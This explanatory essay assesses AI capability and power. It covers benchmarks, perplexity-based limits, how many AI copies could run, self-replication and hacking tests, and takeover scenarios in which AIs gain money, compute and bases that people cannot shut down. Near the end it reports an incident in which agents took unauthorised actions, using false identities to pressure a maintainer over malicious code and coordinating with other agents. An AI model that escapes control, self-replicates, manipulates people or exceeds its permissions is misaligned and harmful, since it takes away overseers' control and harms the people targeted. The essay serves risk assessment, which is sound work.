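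With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. Some researchers also dispute which ability the test measures. ARC Prize meant it to test reasoning, and took Opus 4.6's success with the right harness as evidence that seeing the grid was not the obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores.

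The score doesn't measure speed or cost either, since it counts only moves and a model can think for any length of time between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses. Speed and cost greatly affect what a system could do in the world. Opposition does too, but nothing in these games tries to stop the player from learning the rules.

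### Testing ten faculties

One way to avoid depending on a single test is to use many. Burnell and colleagues, whose standard of comparison is a representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception, which extracts information from the senses
- generation, which produces speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention
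- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Testers would give the AI and the people in the sample the same range of tasks for each faculty, then work out what percentage of the people the AI outperformed. Suppose it beat 95% of them at reasoning, 80% at memory and 30% at social cognition. Under the framework, testers would report all three figures instead of the average of 68%, which would hide the weakness in social cognition. That matters because a serious weakness in any faculty would probably leave the system unable to do some things that most people can.

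The tasks should be private, so that a model can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the results. Each faculty also needs tasks in several formats, since people and AI systems can both do unusually well or badly because of a question's format. Even then, the results may not show how a system compares with the best people. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample, but the sample would probably contain none of the world's best mathematicians or negotiators.

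So far, this is a plan for measurement. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published profiles of imaginary systems only, and they found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Some of these gaps matter for power, because a system would need social cognition to win people over, and metacognition to notice its own mistakes if it had to act for months without help.

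The framework also deliberately excludes response speed, because it depends partly on hardware, and a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure both separately. Two systems with identical profiles but different propensities could behave very differently with the same access.

### The jagged profile in late 2026

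Nobody has yet run the full set of tests, but results from different fields show how uneven current systems are. The most striking results are in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published by djbinder on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

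AI does not appear to have favored problems that a computer can settle by finding a single counterexample. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. On this kind of work, AI is far above any individual mathematician and has outpaced the whole profession.

Medical diagnosis is also a strength, though by a smaller margin and against a weaker comparison group. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a study comparing the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Each had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis, as in real practice, instead of receiving all the facts at once. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference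 materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

Such hard cases favour broad knowledge, because a generalist may never have seen the disease. A hospital would normally send such a patient to a specialist, so the comparison doesn't show that MAI-DxO would beat a hospital. The simulation also provided every test result on request. In a real ward, MAI-DxO could order a scan only if the hospital had connected it to the ordering system, and someone would still have to take the patient to the scanner.

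Judging research proposals is much harder for current models. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety research, then compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

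With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would often score five percentage points above or below 50%, so the differences between these models may be mostly luck. The gap between the best model and the human estimate is too large for luck to explain. The task is also hard for people, who disagreed with the labels almost a quarter of the time.

This pattern fits the ARC Prize Foundation's explanation that today's reasoning models do well where their training covered the necessary knowledge and there is an exact way to check an answer. Mathematics meets both conditions, because a model can practise on millions of problems and a computer can verify a proof. Simulated medical cases have a known diagnosis. But it may take years to find out whether a research proposal is good, and even then experts may disagree.

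If that account is right, the weak areas include some that would matter most to a system acting in the world. Choosing a strategy against people who are trying to stop you is more like judging a research proposal than proving a theorem, because it has no answer key and offers few chances to practise. But the account also implies rapid progress in any area where somebody finds a good way to check answers. The Foundation wrote it in March 2026, when models scored below 1% on the Foundation's test, and Astra nearly completed that test six months later.

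Raw scores can exaggerate this unevenness. The AGI Society lists Astra's results as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores alone don't show that Astra is superhuman at the first and below human level at the last, because that depends on how people do on the same tests. Most people would score close to zero on the mathematics, and without knowing how people do on AutomationBench, we can't tell whether 41.4% is good or bad.

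### Setting legal limits by level

A legislature that wanted to ban a level of AI would need to say which systems have reached it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. Without the precursor traits, the ban might apply only once somebody had built a superintelligence. But a lower threshold may also cover a larger number of ordinary systems. The magazine Reason made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill has not become law. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That ban would regulate an activity, so a court would not have to decide how intelligent a system was.

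OpenAI has suggested using a number instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If there are N tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

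loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

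OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in ability, and nobody could have predicted from a loss of 0.76 that a model would solve open problems.

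On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman included the measure in a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Downes thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, since each one could move. Whether that is true depends on how demanding the safeguards are. In Pachocki's version, companies would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. This at least ties the permitted level to people's ability to supervise the system, which partly determines who would win a conflict.

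However, perplexity does not fit well with limits "relative to people", because its formula does not include human performance. A loss of 0.76 does not correspond to any percentile of programmers or mathematicians, so someone would need other tests to find out how a model with that loss compares with them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on pretraining loss. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for good results, which is how it learns to solve scientific problems and write working programs. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage.

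*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) tabulates the figures from Kaplan's post for four OpenAI models, and they show how much this can matter. The index is Anthropic's own measure of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so it would be the first to hit a limit on loss, although o1 and o3 are more capable.

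Kaplan also objected that a company could shift its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the evaluation, and that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not values.

Ivanov's study of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), suggests how much progress such a cap would leave untouched. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of these downloadable models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to those models, especially since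 companies under a cap would put more effort into the other methods.

Even if loss tracked ability perfectly, it would not measure how much real-world power a model has. A model has the same loss on an isolated server as when a bank lets it control payments, and the same loss whether one copy is running or a million. A limit on loss would restrict which models companies could build, but not how much access they gave those models.

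Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to bars than to tiers, because they depend on more than how well the model thinks. For example, a model's ability to evade monitoring depends on who is watching and with what tools, so a company could reduce that ability by monitoring the model better, without changing the model.

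## How copies and speed turn human-level AI into a superhuman workforce

A company that has built one human-level AI can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Although no copy would be smarter than a person, together they might do more thinking than all of humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky compared the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

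### What software can do that a brain can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. All six grow with computing power, so better computers would widen the gap between AI and people.

The simplest advantage is the speed of input and output. A language model can take in several books in seconds, while a person needs most of a working day to read one.

More computing power can also speed up an AI's thinking, either by making each step of reasoning faster or by letting the AI follow several lines of thought at once. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users of an AI service expect at least 35 tokens a second, about four times the human rate. A rack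 of chips serves many users at once, but beyond a certain number, each extra user slows the answers to everyone else. The same hardware can therefore run many slow copies or fewer fast ones.

AI can also have a far larger working memory than a person, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet. But the more material a model holds in working memory, the less text the same chips can produce. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of material to read, but only 500 million if each came with 128,000. An AI worker that has to remember a long project may therefore cost many times as much to run as one that answers short questions.

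An AI can move to a different computer, perhaps even while it is running, so it can outlive its hardware or switch to something faster. Developers can also copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause, back up and restart the copies. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives a practical use for copying. Human projects often have to wait for the one person who understands some part of the work, but a team of AIs could clone that member.

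The last advantage is shared experience. Developers can record what one copy saw and did, and use the recording to train the others. Copies with identical designs can also pool the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. However, Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones. Current models also struggle to learn from experience in the first place, according to a test based on a complex board game described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

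### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Faster reading and thinking lead towards speed superintelligence, while copying and shared experience lead towards collective superintelligence. A larger working memory might also improve the quality of thinking somewhat, since a lawyer who could hold the entire tax code in mind would notice connections that others miss. But most of the six advantages would do little to make a single copy a better thinker. Genewein and colleagues accept this but find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast human-level copies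 would amount to superintelligence.

Running more copies of an AI can't always substitute for running one faster. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, each of which takes an hour of human thought and depends on the step before. One copy thinking at fifty times human speed would finish in 20 hours, but fifty copies at human speed would still need 1,000 hours, because only one could work at a time. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to combine speed and numbers, running about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power.

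Neither speed nor numbers can reliably replace quality of thought. There were plenty of other physicists in Einstein's time. Second Thoughts reports a common view among physicists that somebody else would eventually have found special relativity, but that general relativity might have taken much longer to discover without him.

### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky's estimate of how many copies a company could run rests on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He compared this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a fortune to develop but costs very little to run on one computer. A company that has just finished training a model also has the hardware it used, and can turn it over to running copies. The number of copies it could run for a year is

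copies = training compute / (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that a human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers), and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The amount of computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is roughly 320 million years, or run 320 million copies for one year each.

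Karnofsky called this "several hundred million" and noted that it was over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about five billion. Comparing the number of copies to the number of people understates the copies' working time, because a copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time worker works about 2,000. Counted in hours, 320 million copies would do the work of about 1.4 billion full-time workers. That is still less than humanity's combined effort, but Karnofsky expected the number of copies to grow quickly once they were earning money to rent more hardware and finding ways to use it more efficiently.

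The inputs assume a very large amount of hardware. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of the essay, points out that 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of the world's annual output. Prices have been falling, but somebody would still have to build the chips before hundreds of millions of copies could run.

### The same calculation with newer figures

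The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's 10³⁰. With his estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, the same calculation gives only 160,000 copies. Newer models have probably used more training compute, since the amount used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would come about five years after Grok 4.

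Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human-level AI have changed too. Karnofsky had to guess, but Epoch AI could start from a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5, which it estimates uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. It is harder to work out how many tokens equal a day of human work. At human thinking speed, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that the testing organisation METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

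At the low end of these ranges, a day's work takes 10¹¹ × 240,000, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the high end, it takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 8,000,000, or 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 250 working days a year, the computing that went into Grok 4 could run between 420,000 and 83 million workers for a year. The real numbers would be lower, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when running a model than when training one.

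Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI was using to serve customers in 2025 could support about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers could do only tasks that AI can already do, so 7 million of them could not replace 7 million employees. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate of the brain's, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gives only about 100,000 workers.

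People also disagree about whose chips to count. A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used a method like Karnofsky's, argued for counting most of the world's, because a company with human-level AI could turn computing power directly into revenue and so outbid every other customer for it. The reply was that long-term contracts would probably tie up some of the supply, and that it was unclear how quickly the company could get more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so at Karnofsky's figure for computing power per copy, the world's chips could support about 300 million copies. That assumes the chips all run at full speed, but Epoch AI thinks that chips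 serving GPT-5 manage only 5–30% of it.

| Computing power | Cost of one worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run for 2036 | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 320 million for a year |
| Grok 4's training run | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 160,000 for a year |
| Grok 4's training run | GPT-5's tokens per working day | 420,000 to 83 million for a year |
| OpenAI's chips for serving users, 2025 | GPT-5's tokens per working day | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
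| The world's AI chips | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 300 million at full speed |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 2,000 because Karnofsky's imagined training run is that much larger than Grok 4's. For Grok 4's training run, the estimate ranges from 160,000 to as many as 83 million, depending on how one worker is measured. The uncertainty may be even greater for the first human-level AI. Another commenter on *Counting AGIs* expected developers to reach that point only by using enormous computing power on each task, in which case few copies could run at first. Still, even the lowest figure in the table is far larger than the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at about 10,000.

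### How fast the numbers could grow

Whatever its starting size, the AI workforce could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, by multiplying three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get the same result from a third of the computing. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. If 7 million AI workers multiplied at that rate, there would be 7 billion after three years, more than the world's working-age population.

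Spending can't keep growing 2.5 times a year for long. Ten years of that growth would multiply it by about 9,500. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Multiplying that by 9,500 would give several times the world's economic output.

Even if spending didn't grow, better hardware and algorithms would make a fixed workload at least four times cheaper each year. Genewein and colleagues calculate that a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At the same rate, a workforce of 7 million AI workers would grow to about 450 million in three years. But this assumes that the workers themselves don't change. If more useful models need much more computing, or if companies use the savings for research, the workforce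 will grow more slowly. Genewein and colleagues think this is especially likely in contests such as cyber-defence, where each side has a reason to use the best model available and run it as much as possible.

### What limits a very large workforce

Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing roughly tenfold. Anyone who wanted to run millions more copies would therefore have to take chips from paying customers or from research. Governments might also compete for chips. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* predicts that the United States and China will struggle over chips and raw materials long before anyone has hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, and will use the AIs they have for military purposes.

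Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. Three copies of one model may miss it for the same reason, so the risk could stay close to one in ten. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this lack of variety a severe limitation of current AI. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to fix this eventually, because they can alter an AI far more easily than a brain, and AI teams might then be more varied than human ones.

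Some work can't be divided among more workers. Doubling everything in a factory can double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one. Trammell gives the example of a factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. If a ten-year project includes one year of experiments that have to be done in sequence, a million workers might finish the rest in an afternoon, but the project would still take a year. Faster thinking wouldn't help much either if the delay came from waiting for cells to grow or concrete to cure.

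Coordination becomes harder as a group grows. A team of 100 has 4,950 pairs of members who might need to talk to each other, and a team of a million has about 500 billion. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* asks what a manager at a trading firm would do with a million new staff. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to manage, but even a thousand office workers need careful organisation to do things in the right order and avoid duplicating work. The critique also suggests ways round the problem. Companies could adapt gradually as AI improves, more capable AIs could supervise the rest, and scientific research may divide up more easily than most office work.

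AI teams should at least be easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with everything their colleagues know, and Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would remove many layers of management. Trammell agrees that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large improvement, but thinks it would happen only once. After that, the useful size of a team would depend on how quickly people or AIs found better ways to divide the work.

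### Evidence from teams of agents

The most impressive large AI projects so far have involved work that divides well. Genewein and colleagues cite one project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. The parts of a large program can be translated separately, and searches for flaws can run at the same time. It is also fairly easy to check whether translated code runs or whether a flaw is real, so one copy's mistake need not ruin the others' work.

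Longer and less orderly work still needs a lot of human help. The investor Tunguz, citing OpenAI's figures on its own use of agents, reports that a fortyfold rise in spending on computing brought only three times as many hours of work. The spending figure is weak evidence about teams of agents, because the extra money may have paid for more expensive models as well as more agents. Tunguz also reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. A company whose agents need help that often can't run a million of them without a very large human staff.

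Nobody knows how many agents can usefully work on one problem, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. That would show when extra agents start to duplicate work and how much the agents gain from better coordination tools. Genewein and colleagues also consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more by working together than its members would in total by working alone.

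### Which bars numbers can clear

One copy of an AI is enough to do one job, so the number of copies mainly affects how many jobs AI can do and at what price. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Once AI can do a job at that price, enough copies could affect a whole profession.

Running many copies could also greatly speed up research. Seven million digital workers would be about 700 times the staff of the leading AI companies. Research would speed up by less than 700 times, because experiments take time and use the same chips as the workers. But a large gain still seems likely in any field where much of the work is coding, calculation or searching through possibilities.

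Enough human-level copies could meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence on work that divides well. In a year, 7 million workers would do 7 million person-years of work, 35 times the 200,000 the standard requires. But the standard covers virtually all tasks, including problems that depend on an idea none of the copies can have. Adding more copies might never solve those.

Taking control is different because it depends on access and opposition as well as labour. Copies run on hardware that somebody owns and can switch off. Karnofsky thought that a large population of copies would probably find a way round this, for example by recruiting people to rent servers for it. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* also finds an AI takeover plausible, but not dependent on hundreds of millions of copies. That seems right, because a few thousand copies with control of important systems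 might be more dangerous than a hundred million that can only answer questions, and people opposing a takeover could run copies of their own.

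## What an AI system can gain through network access

A hundred million copies of an AI that can only answer questions need people to act on the answers. An internet connection removes much of that dependence, because people already do business, hire staff and rent computers without meeting anyone. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares AIs with this access to a huge population of skilled people on another planet. Those people have no bodies or weapons on Earth, but they could earn money here, pay others to act for them and look for flaws in the computers we rely on. Karnofsky thinks we should worry about such a population, and therefore about a similar number of AIs without bodies.

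The comparison understates how easily people could shut the AIs down. AIs run on machines in our buildings, whereas people on another planet would have their own computers and power stations, which nobody on Earth could switch off. The argument therefore relies heavily on Karnofsky's further claim that AIs could get computing power that people couldn't shut down.

### From first permissions to outside resources

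A network connection alone gives an AI system very little, because what it can do at first depends on the accounts, tools and permissions people give it. An assistant with read-only access to one company's files could learn a great deal but couldn't change anything. With an email address, a payment card and permission to rent servers, the same model could do much of what a remote employee does. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people increasingly let AI agents carry out high-stakes work such as transferring assets.

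Anything beyond those first permissions has to come from somebody else, who may refuse.

| Possible gain | What the system would need | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Something to sell or somebody to cheat, and an account to hold the proceeds | Customers and banks |
| Computing power | Money and a willing provider, or a way into someone else's machines | Cloud companies and owners |
| Data | Permission to read it, or a flaw that exposes it | The data's owner |
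| Human help | Wages or persuasion | The person it asks, and anyone that person tells |

An AI can use money to rent servers, run more copies of itself on them, and have the copies earn more money. North Korea has shown that a determined group can get rich through hacking and cryptocurrency theft despite opposition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the country has taken billions this way and suggests that an AI on the loose could copy its tactics. But North Korea's hackers have a state to protect them, while an AI's servers would be in a country whose police could seize them.

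### Computing that people can't shut down

Karnofsky accepts that the off switch would be an obstacle for the AIs, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. In his main scenario, people run enormous numbers of AIs throughout the economy. Most of the servers are in a few places, so people could attack them or shut them down if the AIs openly turned on humanity. The AIs would therefore need a base of their own first, which might legally belong to human allies. Karnofsky thinks a modest site could run a huge number of AIs, and that governments might eventually hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

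He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. That would leave much computing power that could run more of them, a situation Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped would have little competition for servers.

Karnofsky offers these as speculative illustrations. Their weakest point seems to be the beginning, because the AIs would have to build the base while it was still small enough for one police raid to shut it down. The base would also be hard to overlook. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each copy, a million copies would need about 50,000 H100 chips running at full speed. The chips alone would draw about 35 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 homes. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing needed to a third each year, though, fewer than 2,000 chips would be enough after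 three years.

### Tests of replication

An AI replicates autonomously when it gets the resources to run more copies of itself and starts them without human help. AISI's test of this ability, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover four stages. The AI has to obtain money and computing power, get a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which every copy needs to run), start a copy on new hardware, and keep it running for a long time. The five models in the original study did not pose a credible threat. They could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of simple security setups, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require and to keep copies running.

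In another round, AISI tested seven models, and the best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The standard was undemanding because a model got ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

The best success rate on 11 of the 20 task families rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The best models did well at getting money and computing power but worse at the later stages. AISI still thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real system would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. A system with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, independently of the others, would have only a 13% chance of completing all four. AISI had also not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

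Palisade Research tested the later stages in sequence. Its agents had to break into another machine on a network, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy, which could then attack the next machine. Every target had one of four known types of security flaw. Of two Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, the larger copied itself in 6–19% of attempts and the smaller in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both copied Qwen's weights instead of their own, so the AI they installed was weaker than they were.

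Palisade's experiment, in which AI agents hacked computers and copied themselves onto them, was said to be the first known demonstration of its kind, Min (2026) reported in May in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI spreading on its own. That emphasis seems right for this experiment, since researchers had told the agents to copy themselves.

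### What borrowed hardware adds

An AI system could use other people's computers to break encryption, for example. Much of the internet's encryption has relied on RSA, which is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In February 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number, using as much computing as a single processor core could do in about 2,700 years. A million cores could do the same amount of computing in about a day.

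By the usual formula for the best known method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much computing as factoring an 829-bit one, so a million cores would need roughly half a year. The usual length today is 2,048 bits, which takes about a billion times as much computing as 1,024 bits. Borrowed hardware can therefore make some tasks feasible, but it doesn't help much with a task that much larger. A system acting against its owners' wishes would also have to keep control of the machines until the job was done.

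### Breaking into networks

AISI tests hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must work through. It also gives models shorter tasks, whose length it measures by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. They succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure their limits.

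Mythos Preview also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending either network, and AISI gave the model a foothold inside at the start. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven earlier models on the same two ranges, found that multiplying the computing power spent on an attempt by a given factor brought a similar improvement each time, with no sign of levelling off. More hardware would therefore make a system better at hacking, as well as letting it run more copies of itself.

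A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

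These runs were easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, even on this one network. Still, an attacker who can try again for $50 doesn't need to succeed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

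Success rates are lower on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in such tests, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that a task's difficulty for people only roughly predicts its difficulty for a model. OpenAI considers Astra its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that Astra found exploitable and previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own.

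*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "cybersecurity superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the best people in virtually all kinds of hacking and all industries, including against opponents who adapt. Astra's results don't meet that standard because it solved no elite challenge and faced no opponents on Zero Energy.

### An accidental test on the real internet

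These tests don't measure whether a model can win over real people. AISI got some evidence on that by accident in July 2026, when it ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the companies' filters against hacking turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

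In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent had more success with other AIs. It posted public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

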